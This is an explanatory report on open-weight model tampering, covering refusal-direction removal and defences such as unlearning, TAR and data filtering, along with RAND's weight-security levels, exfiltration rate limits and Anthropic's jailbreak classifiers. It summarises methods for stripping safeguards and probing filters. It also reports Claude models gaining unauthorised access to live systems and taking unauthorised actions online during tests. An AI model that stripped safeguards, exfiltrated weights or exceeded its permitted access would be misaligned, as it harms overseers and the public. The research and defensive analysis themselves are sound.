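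In May 2026, the developer of the program in the FT test reported more than 3,500 altered models and 13 million downloads. The model count is probably too high if it covers only originals. 10a Labs counted 3,471 originals made by every method up to early March, and the program accounted for only about half of those made after it appeared. His total may include repackaged copies. The download count also doesn't measure how many people use the models, since one person can download a model several times and many people can share one copy.

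The growth is easier to establish than the total. 10a Labs counted about 89 new originals a month in the 22 months before the program appeared in late 2025 and about 338 a month afterwards. The number of people or groups making them rose from about 640 to more than 1,055, although 61% of all makers had published only one.

Models with between 3 and 8 billion weights made up 41% of the entries, probably because they run on ordinary laptops and home graphics cards. People have also uploaded altered versions of much larger models, including GLM-5.3 and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1. Those are more capable, but few people have the hardware to run them at home.

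## Can safeguards be built into weights so that they survive tampering?

Ordinary refusals are easy to remove because the knowledge behind them stays in the weights. Researchers have therefore looked for safeguards with more tamper resistance, the ability to survive deliberate changes to the weights. The best results so far come from keeping dangerous material out of the training data, but this works only for some kinds of knowledge, and users can still supply the missing facts. Defences added after the main training run have mostly failed when other researchers attacked them.

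No safeguard built into weights can survive all tampering because, as Casper and colleagues point out, enough further training on enough data can undo it. Developers can only hope to make tampering difficult. Making it harder than training a comparable model from scratch would add no protection, since an attacker who could do that wouldn't need to tamper with someone else's model.

### Unlearning

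Unlearning means training a finished model further so that it loses particular knowledge, or at least can't use it. The developer collects a "forget set" of material on the unwanted subject and a "retain set" of harmless text. The LLMU method increases the model's errors on the forget set, while RMU disrupts the model's internal activations when it processes that set.

Circuit breaking also works on activations. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes it as training the model to keep its activations on harmless text unchanged and to shift its activations on harmful text to be at right angles to the old ones. The shift is meant to stop later layers from extracting the original information.

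These methods work well until someone changes the weights. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) tested them on a Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights. The test used WMDP, a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions about expert knowledge related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons but not itself hazardous. RMU reduced the model's score on the biology questions from 70.5% to 31.2%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. The researchers then trained the model further in 26 different ways, and its average score rose back to 64.9%.

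The knowledge seems to have stayed in the model. O'Brien and colleagues cite a 2023 finding by Jain and colleagues that further training usually puts a thin wrapper around a model's abilities without changing them much, so a little more training brings them back. Casper and colleagues report that attackers have consistently undone the best unlearning methods within dozens of training steps, each one a small adjustment to the weights.

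An attacker doesn't need harmful data to undo circuit breaking. When O'Brien and colleagues trained their circuit-broken models on a standard collection of Wikipedia text, the protection soon stopped working.

### Training against simulated attacks

Tamirisa and colleagues designed a method called Tampering Attack Resistance, or TAR, to make safeguards last longer. It starts with a model that already has a safeguard, such as unlearning. The developer repeatedly attacks a copy of the model, measures how much harmful ability the attack recovers, and adjusts the original weights so that a similar attack would recover less. In slightly simplified notation, the training looks for the weights θ that make this sum as small as possible:

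> a · E[ T(attack(θ)) ] + b · R(θ)

Here θ stands for all the model's weights and attack(θ) for the weights after a simulated attack. T is a penalty that falls as the attacked model gets worse at the harmful task. E averages this penalty over attacks drawn from a set the developer chose. R is a penalty for losing useful abilities, measured on the model before any attack. The numbers a and b set how much each penalty counts. For biology, the researchers set a to 4 and b to 1.

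Without R, the developer could resist every attack by replacing the weights with random noise, which would also make the model useless. R has two parts:

> R(θ) = E[ prediction error on x + ‖h(x) − h₀(x)‖² ]

In this formula, x is a piece of harmless text and E is an average over many such pieces. h(x) is the set of activations that the text produces in the current model, and h₀(x) is the set it produced before tamper-resistance training. The last term is the squared distance between them, which grows as the model's internal handling of harmless text drifts from where it started.

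The results depended heavily on the choice of T. When the researchers rewarded the model for making the attacker's training error as large as possible, the error rose sharply during the first few steps of each simulated attack and then fell again, so a patient attacker would still have succeeded. For dangerous knowledge, they got better results by rewarding uncertainty in the model's predictions. With this version of T, the attacked model spreads its predictions over many possible next words, and by the end of training it did so throughout the simulated attack.

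Each simulated attack had 64 steps, and calculating exactly how every original weight affects the outcome would take too much computation. The researchers therefore approximated the attack as a fixed shift in the weights, worked out what correction would have helped the attacked copy, and applied that correction to the original. They did this 750 times for each type of dangerous knowledge.

The table gives scores on the WMDP questions before and after real attacks, averaged over all the attacks. Lower scores mean that the safeguard held.

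| Subject | No safeguard | LLMU, before and after | RMU, before and after | TAR, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5% | 29.9%, 61.3% | 31.2%, 64.9% | 28.1%, 35.2% |
| Chemistry | 47.8% | 30.1%, 44.3% | 27.5%, 46.0% | 28.4%, 27.1% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 27.6%, 41.3% | 29.5%, 42.2% | 23.6%, 28.6% |

TAR clearly did best, but it also lowered the model's score on a test of general knowledge by an average of 10.6 percentage points. That is a large loss for a product that has to compete with unprotected models. TAR was also less effective at protecting refusals than at suppressing knowledge. After tampering, harmful requests succeeded 63.9% of the time against the TAR model and 72.5% against the ordinary one.

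The average in the formula covers only attacks that the developer chose to include, so nothing in the training makes the model resist any others. The simulated attacks also have to be short, because the developer has to run every one of them during training. Still, in tests, the protection carried over to most attacks of 500 steps, including some that used unfamiliar data. It was weaker against some attacks that adjusted the weights differently from the simulated ones. Tamirisa and colleagues showed that more training could repair particular weaknesses, but a developer can't retrain copies that people have already downloaded.

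A later method, SEAM, is meant to ensure that training a model to be harmful also damages it. SEAM compares the direction in which training would push the weights to improve harmful answers with the direction that would improve ordinary ones, using the cosine of the angle between them. The cosine is 1 when the directions are the same and −1 when they are opposite, and SEAM trains the model to make it as low as possible. Training the model to be more harmful should then also make its ordinary answers worse.

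SEAM and TAR both assume that the attacker will train the model. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) tried attacks that need the weights but no further training, including Arditi and colleagues' removal of the refusal direction. On one standard test, a Llama 3.1 model protected by SEAM complied with 2% of harmful requests before the refusal direction was removed and 73% afterwards. Compliance rose from 5% to 26% with TAR, and from 13% to 85% in the model with neither defense.

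These figures make the attack look somewhat stronger than it would be with one altered model, because Kuo and colleagues made 96 altered versions and counted a request as successful if any of them answered it. When they chose one version in advance, the SEAM model still complied with 58% of the requests, but the TAR model complied with only 6%, though this rose to 30% on another test. Someone who has the weights can easily try many versions, so a developer can't rely on the lower numbers.

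The researchers then added this kind of alteration to the attacks used to train the defences, which reduced the success rates by 10% to 20%. The improvement is useful, but the researchers already knew about the attack they added.

### Leaving the material out of the training data

If a model has never learned something, an attacker has to teach it. O'Brien and colleagues tested how well withholding knowledge works as a safeguard by training several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, some on unfiltered text and others on text from which they had removed material related to biological threats.

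Their filter worked in two stages to limit the computation needed to process hundreds of millions of documents. The first stage searched for words on a list of technical terms, and more than 90% of documents passed because they contained too few of them. A small language model trained on examples labelled by experts then selected which of the remaining documents to remove. The researchers also tried a stricter version that skipped the second stage and removed every document the word search had flagged, about 8% of the total. Even this version didn't lower the models' scores on unrelated subjects.

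The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder of two tests of the unwanted knowledge. The researchers then attacked them with up to 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens (word fragments) of text on the filtered subject, which took about 17 hours on two high-end chips. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models given the best defences after their initial training. Training on Wikipedia text, which had undone circuit breaking, had no effect on them.

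It is less clear whether this would stop a determined attacker. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps isn't much in absolute terms and that someone who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands. They think good training data may be harder to get than computing time. Other researchers spent more than $200,000 creating the WMDP questions and accompanying documents, which are fairly harmless, and a collection of truly dangerous material could require rarer expertise. Casper and colleagues, a group that includes the researchers who led *Deep Ignorance*, are more cautious. They note that thousands of steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars, and that nobody knows how much of an obstacle the data would be.

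The filtered models could still use dangerous information they had never learned when it was in the prompt. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers, and the models answered well when given the relevant summary. This matters because many models can now search the web and read the results. Circuit breaking made a model worse at using such passages, and combining it with filtering gave better protection than either alone. But no combination withstood an attacker who both trained the model further and supplied the passage.

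This failure may be less serious than it sounds, because a person who can find the right passage can read it without a model. But a model might explain a difficult paper or combine information from several. Human experts find answers online better than novices do, and Casper and colleagues suspect that a model without knowledge of a field would also search less well, but they know of no direct test on large models.

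A hosted model's ability to use supplied information could even be an advantage. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a provider could filter the training data and give trusted users, such as vaccine researchers, access to a separate database of sensitive material. An open-weight developer cannot restrict the database once someone has a copy of it.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching models false information about biological threats. This did not clearly improve on filtering and often raised the models' scores on tests of the unwanted knowledge. The researchers suspect that the invented documents made the models more familiar with biology in general, which helped them guess the answers.

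Filtering training data works better against scientific knowledge than against toxic language. O'Brien and colleagues suggest this is because scientific knowledge consists of precise facts found in a small share of documents, whereas a model needs no particular facts to be rude or compliant. Some models trained without toxic text were even easier to manipulate in certain ways, perhaps because their training data contained too little harmful behaviour for them to recognise it.

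How much data the filter removes matters too. OpenAI roughly halved the amount of some biology data when it trained gpt-oss, its open-weight model of August 2025. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, found that it still did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a comparable OpenAI model trained without that reduction. A fact that appears half as often in trillions of words may still appear often enough for a model to learn it. The successful filters in *Deep Ignorance* removed far more of the relevant material, but they were tested on much smaller models that weren't competitive even for their size, so the result may not hold for a leading model.

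### Comparing defences under the same attacks

Most researchers test their own defences with their own choice of attacks, which makes the results hard to compare. *TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) introduces a common test and applies it to 21 open-weight models. Five of these were versions of the same Llama 3 model with different defences added by other researchers.

The researchers used nine kinds of tampering. Six trained the model on harmful examples, two trained it only on harmless ones, and one changed its internal representations while it was running. An automated grader scored the answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was. They tried 40 variations of each attack on each model and kept the most harmful result, as a real attacker would.

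The researchers ignored any result in which the model lost more than 10% of its score on a test of knowledge and reasoning. Without this rule, an attack could appear successful even if it produced a model that complied with every request but could answer few questions correctly. One model's accuracy fell from 59% to 18% when they maximised harmfulness alone.

Tampering succeeded against every model tested. Each model's highest harmfulness score was above 0.74, and undefended models with 7 or 8 billion weights reached 0.86 to 0.90. Even training on harmless data made models more willing to help with harmful requests.

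TAR reduced the worst result by more than any other defence, but only by 0.12. The protected model also scored about 18% on the test of knowledge and reasoning before any attack, compared with about 45% for the original. Most of that loss came from wrong answers, and some from answers in the wrong format. Another defence, CRL, kept the model's abilities and reduced average harmfulness after harmless training from 0.35 to 0.26. Under malicious attacks, the average was 0.85 with or without CRL. It might therefore suit a developer who mainly worries about customers weakening refusals by accident.

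Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences to three models themselves, and none withstood the attacks while preserving the model's abilities. Some did better when the researchers weakened the attack by making it short and using only 2% harmful examples. Against this weaker attack, a defence called Booster cut one model's harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full-strength version, harmfulness scores stayed at 0.82 or higher.

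Larger models don't appear to resist tampering better. In a smaller set of tests, a Llama 3 model with 70 billion weights reached 0.93 under an attack that took the 8-billion version to 0.83. TamperBench tests whether models keep refusing, and it hasn't yet been used on models with filtered training data, so its results don't contradict those of *Deep Ignorance*.

### Why resistance is hard to measure

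Casper and colleagues list 16 unsolved technical problems in managing the risks of open-weight models, several of which concern testing. Papers on new defences often report that a model withstood thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples. When other researchers attack the same kinds of defences, the best hold for only a few hundred training steps. This can happen even when the original researchers tested carefully, because a defence that withstands one attack may still fail against another.

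Testers can't try every possible attack on a model's safeguards. An attacker can vary the data, the length of the training, the size of each adjustment and the training method, and a model that resists one combination may fail against another. Nobody yet knows which combinations a tester needs to include. Most studies also look only at attacks that train the model further. People can weaken safeguards by deleting some of a model's weights, merging the model with another or rounding its weights to save space, and researchers haven't properly tested tamper-resistant models against these changes.

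Researchers don't agree on how to measure the resources an attack requires. They may count steps, examples, computing time or human effort, and a defence can look strong by one measure and weak by another. For example, two chips completed ten thousand steps in less than a day, so an attack with many steps can still require little computing time.

Multiple-choice tests can make a model seem to know about dangerous biology when it is only good at taking such tests. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scored 46% on the WMDP biology questions, far above the 25% expected from guessing. They removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and used a second format that didn't show the options together.

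### Testing the altered model before release

A developer can also assume that someone will remove the safeguards, and so test how dangerous the model would be without them. Testing only the original version can't show this, because a model that refuses every question about weapons scores zero whether or not it could answer them.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) sets out two questions that OpenAI considered before releasing the models. The first was whether an attacker could train the larger model to reach what OpenAI calls "High" capability in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity. In biology, "High" means giving novices meaningful help to create known biological threats. The second was whether the release would significantly advance what open-weight models could do in biology.

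Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI imagined a skilled attacker who had millions of dollars' worth of computing time but could not train a model like gpt-oss from scratch. They used OpenAI's own reinforcement learning methods to make gpt-oss as dangerous as they could. Rewarding it for answering unsafe requests brought refusals close to zero without reducing its general ability. For biology, they also trained it to browse the web, answer specialised questions and find deliberate mistakes in laboratory protocols. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 puzzles from hacking competitions.

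The researchers compared the biology version of gpt-oss with OpenAI's o3, a hosted model that the company had rated below "High". The altered model scored one point higher than o3 on one of four internal tests and lower on the other three. It did worse than human experts at finding mistakes in protocols. On tests by SecureBio, a non-profit, it did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than a version of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 that could browse the web.

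The cybersecurity training hardly helped. The original model had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove, and most of its failures came from general weaknesses such as poor use of time or giving up too early. Without hints, the original model, the altered version and o3 all failed to complete any of the simulated network attacks.

OpenAI's safety advisers concluded that gpt-oss hadn't reached "High" in either area even after this training. Another open-weight model already scored about as well as the unaltered gpt-oss on most of the biology tests. OpenAI went on to release gpt-oss.

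This is better evidence than a refusal score, but it can't establish the worst case. Wallace and colleagues say that their training data was limited, that better software around the model might have improved its results, and that an attacker could try restoring the biology documents OpenAI had removed. They also didn't give the competing open models the same treatment, so they underestimated how dangerous those models could become, which would exaggerate how much danger gpt-oss added.

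Comparing each new model with those already available can also let risk build to a dangerous level, because no single release looks important if each developer's model is only slightly more dangerous than the last. Wallace and colleagues raise this problem themselves and recommend judging absolute risk as well. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, also object that OpenAI applied its own standards without outside oversight. They add that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks and published no comparable tests.

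Few developers seem to have followed OpenAI's example. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025), Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues found no sign in public documents that leading open-weight developers thoroughly tested their models with the safeguards removed. They noted that Meta generally didn't publish figures for the dangerous abilities of its Llama models. In March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported testing it with harmful training before release. Companies may run such tests privately, but outsiders can't check them.

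Amazon released Ergo in December 2026. By Amazon's own measurements, it outperforms GPT-5.5, a much newer model than o3, according to Mediasat's *Amazon releases Ergo, an AI model companies can run on their own* (2026). The earlier finding that an altered gpt-oss was no more dangerous than o3 is therefore of little help in judging how dangerous an altered Ergo would be. The published results that Mediasat describes cover coding, business tasks, speed and cost, so they don't show what Ergo could do if someone trained it to cause harm.

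Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework* commits the company to applying safeguards once a model's dangerous abilities cross a critical threshold. Whether an open-weight model crosses it may depend on which version Amazon tests, the one it publishes or the most dangerous one that someone else could make from it. Business Standard's *Amazon Ergo enters open-weight AI race with 1.1-trillion-parameter model* reports that Ergo's licence lets people modify the model and pass it on if they follow Amazon's acceptable use policy. That policy gives Amazon grounds to object to misuse it hears about, but it doesn't make the weights harder to change.

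Outsiders can test an altered model after its release, as Anthropic did with GLM-5.3. By then the developer can no longer keep the weights private.

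## How do developers keep weights from being stolen?

Safeguards inside the weights rarely survive tampering, so the developer of a closed model has to keep the files away from anyone who might alter them. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the US research organisation RAND, is a widely used guide to doing so. It draws on interviews with 32 experts, including government security specialists and senior staff at leading AI companies. The report focuses on weights partly because they are so expensive to produce. It cites training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, whereas generating a thousand tokens with a finished model cost less than half a cent.

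The researchers also listed 38 methods of attack. Some require only a stolen password or outdated software, while others involve bribery, tampering with a supplier's equipment or an armed break-in. Attackers have already used the vast majority of these methods, though not necessarily against AI companies. Strong protection against one kind of attack does little against another, so a company with excellent software security can still lose its weights to an employee who takes a bribe.

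### RAND's five security levels

RAND sorts attackers into five classes by their resources and abilities. It then defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the class of attacker each should stop.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random | Multifactor login, standard commercial security products |
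| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, monitoring of every copy, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Restricted software for using the weights, approval by several people, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies in their standard operations | Encryption while the model runs, hardware limits on outgoing data, four independent layers |
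| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | Storage on a completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, eight independent layers |

Each level includes the measures of all the levels below it. RAND presents the lists as a starting point for security teams, and a company that implements every measure can still be insecure if it has forgotten a poorly protected copy of the weights.

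The higher levels require more layers because RAND assumes that strong attackers know about unreported software flaws. Suppose an attacker has a one-in-five chance of getting past any single layer. The chance of getting past two layers is one in 25, past four is one in 625, and past eight is about one in 390,000. These odds hold only if the layers are independent. If one administrator's password opens three of them, those three are effectively one layer.

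States can also try repeatedly. The SL4 class includes countries that can run more than 100 such operations a year. If such a country made 100 independent attempts against one developer, each with a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed would be about 63%.

RAND's experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed deeply about the top two levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. Public evidence can't easily settle this, because many of the national security experts said the vast majority of such operations they knew of had never become public.

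RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from the national security community. In May 2026, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published the first version of a standard for reaching it, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo, who led the RAND study, proposes a national effort to reach SL5 quickly and warns that AI models will increasingly help attackers who have fewer resources. If so, criminal groups could use methods that only states could manage when RAND defined its classes of attacker, and a developer that had prepared for criminals would become less secure even if its defenses stayed the same.

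### Limiting what insiders can do

Both LLaMA and Miqu leaked through people who apparently had permission to hold the files. RAND's experts generally agreed that insiders are a significant risk, but protection against them begins only at SL3. It has to cover disgruntled employees, employees who are bribed or blackmailed, and people who took the job to steal. The same controls help against an outsider who has taken over an employee's account, since the company's systems can't easily distinguish the two.

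The simplest control is to let fewer people access the weights, but RAND's experts disagreed about how few. Some insisted that the weights can't be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens. Others considered such a cut unnecessary, impractical or unjustified, because researchers need to work with the models.

Developers can avoid some of this conflict by letting people use the weights without being able to copy them. At SL3, a researcher sends a job to a restricted program, which runs the model and returns the result but offers no way to download the weights. RAND recommends keeping that program small, with as little outside code as possible, so that attackers have fewer flaws to find. More people can then work with the model without each becoming a possible source of a leak.

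Some tasks still require direct access, such as moving the weights to a new data centre. A developer can require two people to approve these tasks, so that bribing or impersonating one employee isn't enough. Two employees could still conspire, and a busy colleague might approve a request without checking it. Logs and alerts for unusual activity give the security team another chance to notice an attempted theft.

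At SL4, the checks extend to occasional tests of employees' integrity and vetting of investors, who might otherwise use their position to demand access. From SL3 up, RAND also wants the developer to monitor the whole supply chain, including software, hardware and even air conditioners. This is reasonable, since the group that used Claude Mythos Preview without permission got in through a contractor's environment, and the second Fireworks breach came through an outside cloud provider.

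Developers may be slow to adopt even basic rules. In *Security*, an undated talk given after RAND's report, the speaker said that some developers still sometimes kept weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops. RAND rules this out at SL2. Someone who stole such a laptop would bypass most of the data centre's protections.

### Encryption and isolation

Developers can encrypt weights while they are stored on a disk or sent between computers. Weights are harder to protect while the model is running, because an ordinary computer decrypts them into its memory so the chip can calculate with them. An intruder who controls the machine, or a dishonest administrator, may be able to read them there.

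Confidential computing is meant to close this gap. The hardware encrypts the memory and decrypts the weights only inside a protected part of the chip that the machine's administrators can't read. Before the weights' owner releases the decryption key, the chip supplies cryptographic evidence of which software it is running. If someone has replaced the approved program with one that copies the weights, the owner can withhold the key.

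RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that this was the next important step. In mid-2024 they thought it was achievable soon but not ready for everyday use. It also leaves the developer relying on the chip's manufacturer, and it can't prevent theft if a flaw in the approved program lets the weights out.

Isolating the stored weights gives attackers fewer ways to reach them. At SL4, a developer separates the weights from the rest of the company's network and uses specialised hardware for every connection to the outside. RAND doesn't rely on software alone at this level, because an attacker who finds an unknown flaw in a program could switch off protections that depend on it. At SL5, the developer keeps the stored weights on a network with no connection to the outside world. Staff can enter only under supervision, and strict rules on moving data should stop even approved people from carrying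 much of it out.

A model that serves customers can't be cut off in this way because it has to receive requests and send answers. RAND therefore makes an exception for weights in everyday use, which leaves those copies as a likely target. It recommends developing a machine-learning version of the hardware security module, a sealed device that organisations use to perform calculations with encryption keys without revealing them. The new device would hold the weights and release only the model's answers.

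### Limiting how fast data can leave

The size of a leading model makes it harder to steal. A password or a page of secret code can leave a network in an instant, but the weights of the largest models take up terabytes. A developer can take advantage of this by capping the rate at which data leaves the computers that hold them. The minimum time for a theft is then easy to calculate:

> time = size of the weights ÷ maximum outgoing rate

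Developers can cap how fast data leaves the servers that hold the weights. Copying out a one-terabyte model takes about 28 hours at 10 megabytes a second, but about 116 days at 100 kilobytes a second. The slower rate gives the security team more time to notice, but a cap only delays the theft, so somebody has to be watching the traffic.

The limit also has to apply to the combined traffic on every route out of the network. A thief who could use 100 connections at once, each capped at 100 kilobytes a second, could copy a one-terabyte model in 28 hours instead of 116 days. A thief can also save time by rounding the weights to make the files smaller, and whoever leaked Miqu released a rounded copy. Rounding that shrank a one-terabyte model to a quarter of its size would cut the 116 days to 29.

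The cap on outgoing data is hard to set low enough because the model's answers to customers count toward it. A 500-word answer takes up about 3 kilobytes as plain text, so a limit of 100 kilobytes a second allows about 33 such answers a second. A very popular service needs far more. A service that gave a billion of these answers a day would send out about 3 terabytes of text, enough to hide a stolen model. Its developer would have to set separate limits for different groups of machines, or check that the data leaving them really is text.

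This helps explain why RAND's experts argued heatedly about rate limits. Some called them an incredibly useful defence that would hardly affect legitimate use, while others thought they would be ineffective and seriously disrupt normal work. Both could be right about different computers, since a tight cap causes little trouble on machines that only store finished weights but is a nuisance for researchers who constantly move large files between systems.

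A thief might avoid the capped connection by carrying the weights out on a storage device or copying them from another site with weaker controls. Distilling the model requires only its answers, which the cap has to let through. People using a stolen account don't need to move the weights.

A cap doesn't protect small secrets either. RAND points out that an engineer can remember a model's architecture, the plan for how its parts fit together. RAND's follow-up study, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, covers the methods developers use to build better models. These methods are spread across code, documents and people's heads, and some can leak through a short conversation or a glance at a screen. Knowing them won't give a thief the finished model, but it could help a competitor with enough computing power train one.

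### What Anthropic has put in place

When RAND published its levels, several AI companies already had policies promising stronger protection for more capable models. These policies often named the attackers a model should be safe from, but RAND found that they did not yet set out concrete security measures.

Anthropic gave more detail in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), published in May when it released Claude Opus 4. The report describes the measures the company adopted under ASL-3, a level on its own scale, which is separate from RAND's. These include requiring two people to approve access to the weights and allowing computers to run only approved programs. Anthropic also set what it called preliminary limits on how fast data could leave the secure environments that held the weights.

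RAND places approval by several people at SL3 on its scale, and strict lists of approved programs and limits on outgoing data at SL4. It wants hardware to enforce those data limits. A company must adopt all the measures required at SL4, not just a few, to reach that level.

ASL-3 also excludes highly sophisticated attackers, on the grounds that the model shouldn't add much to what they can already do, and it requires less protection against some insiders. The policy didn't fully define "insiders", which matters because Anthropic runs its models partly on cloud companies' computers, and those companies' employees might be able to reach the weights.

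Anthropic tightened its security again in the summer of 2026, after incidents involving its own models. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. An outside evaluator had misconfigured the test environment, leaving the models connected to the internet. In a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online.

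After these incidents, which weren't thefts of weights, Anthropic began blocking outgoing traffic from its computing clusters by default and reduced the number of human and automated accounts that could reach weights or customer data, according to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*. Blocking by default is stricter than a cap on outgoing data because data can leave only over approved connections. Reducing automated accounts matters more as companies give more of their work to AI agents. An agent that can read the weights poses the same kind of risk as an employee who can, and an attacker might be able to manipulate it.

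eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* adds that the company reduced standing access, meaning permission that stays open when nobody is using it. If staff have to request access for each task, a stolen account is less likely to have it at the moment of theft.

### Anthropic delays its next model

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would start pre-training its next leading model in January instead of November. It wanted at least six more weeks to improve its security and make its models follow human values and intentions more reliably. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision and that Anthropic would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied by January, WSOC-TV reported.

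Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic has set up highly restricted computing clusters for training and running its most sensitive models. It plans to move more of its research into similar environments to protect its methods as well. It is also replacing software from outside suppliers with its own, partly written with Claude's help. This should reduce the risk of someone tampering with a supplier's code, although new software can have new flaws. More than 100 additional employees, including senior technical leaders, are moving to safety and security projects.

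Anthropic also said it had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Amodei said the number was typical of what companies across the industry were finding now that AI could search for flaws. The total is a poor measure of how much safer the weights have become, because thousands of the issues may have been minor, and a single serious one that the company missed could matter more than all of them. Still, an attacker with similar tools might have found many of these issues first.

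Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that AI companies need to slow down enough to handle the risks. He still opposes stopping development altogether, which he considers infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. WSOC-TV reports that he considers six weeks a substantial delay because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Deutscher (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts* that OpenAI's leaders wrote on the same day that they had taken a similar step with their next flagship model.

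The public has only Anthropic's word for most of this. An outsider can't verify when the company had planned to start training, or whether it would have been ready in November anyway. Anthropic also has something to gain from looking careful. Amodei writes that many people have joined because of its reputation for responsible practices.

Independent evaluators inside the company could check some of these claims. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators, and Amodei wants the law to require every leading developer to admit them and give them access like an employee's. He concedes that without them the public can hardly trust what AI companies say about safety. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, praises Anthropic and OpenAI for agreeing to let evaluators in but argues that neither has given them the full access it promised. One reason is that the companies want to protect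 their intellectual property, and an evaluator with full access is another insider who could leak it.

Evaluators could confirm the delay from plans and computing records, but to find out whether the weights are safer, someone has to try to steal them. Deutscher reports that Amodei wants auditors to do this with simulated cyberattacks. RAND already includes practice thefts in SL4. Such a test can expose weaknesses that checking a list of security measures would miss. If the auditors fail to steal the weights, the company can be more confident that they are safe from criminals than from a major state, which could spend far more time and money on the attempt.

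## How do the filters around a hosted model work, and do they withstand probing?

If a developer keeps the weights private, outsiders have to get past its filters instead, and they need only an account to try. Davies (2025), a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute, reported in the talk *State of Jailbreaks* that testers had broken every leading system they tried, though for some models the time they needed had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months. Davies found little connection between a model's capability and its resistance to attack, and attributed the gains to deliberate engineering.

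Much of that engineering goes into filters. Anthropic has published detailed accounts of its filters, which it calls Constitutional Classifiers. A classifier is a program that sorts its input into categories, here harmful and harmless.

### From written rules to a trained filter

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) explains how Anthropic builds these filters. Staff first write a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules for what the filter should block and allow. For chemical weapons, the blocked subjects include acquiring and purifying restricted chemicals, while the allowed ones include common medications, household chemicals and high-school chemistry. Without the allowed list, the filter would block many more harmless questions.

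Anthropic then has a language model write the many examples the filter needs. This model has not been trained to refuse, so it can produce requests on every subject in the constitution, along with harmful and harmless answers. Other software translates the examples, paraphrases them and rewrites them in the style of known jailbreaks, so the filter learns to recognise a request in many forms. A model also invents new attacks, and contractors supply harmless questions. When a new danger appears, staff can change the rules and generate new examples without waiting for real users to attempt anything.

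Anthropic uses the examples to train two language models as filters. The input filter scores the user's request. It also learns to block users from setting up a code with the main model, because the output filter couldn't interpret a coded answer by itself.

The output filter works while the main model is writing. After each token, it estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, and the system stops the answer if the estimate passes a threshold. Users can therefore start reading straight away instead of waiting for a check of the whole text. During training, the filter's weights change to make this sum as small as possible:

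> λ · N + E(y, p₁) + E(y, p₂) + … + E(y, p_T)

Here y is 1 if the full answer is harmful and 0 if it isn't, T is the number of tokens in the answer, and p₁, p₂ and so on are the filter's estimates after one token, two tokens and so on. E is a penalty that grows as an estimate moves away from y. N is the filter's error at ordinary next-word prediction, included so that the filter doesn't fit the training examples too narrowly, and λ sets the weight of N.

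As training continues, Sharma and colleagues gradually replace each estimate with the highest one so far. This matches how the filter works in use, where a single high score is enough to block an answer and nothing later in the text can bring it back.

### Missed harm and false alarms

Lowering a filter's threshold catches more harmful text but also blocks more harmless text. Anthropic's first prototype would have refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude's website. An improved version refused an extra 0.38% of conversations and increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%. In an automated test, it cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%.

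The 0.38% increase amounts to only about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000. Anthropic's summary of the research, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), notes that the increase wasn't statistically significant. Chemistry questions had more false alarms than this average suggests.

Even a very accurate filter produces mostly false alarms when few requests are harmful. Suppose a provider receives a million requests, and 20 come from people seeking help with a weapon. A filter that catches 95% of those and wrongly blocks 0.05% of the rest would stop 19 harmful requests and about 500 harmless ones, so the provider couldn't reasonably treat everyone it blocks as a suspect.

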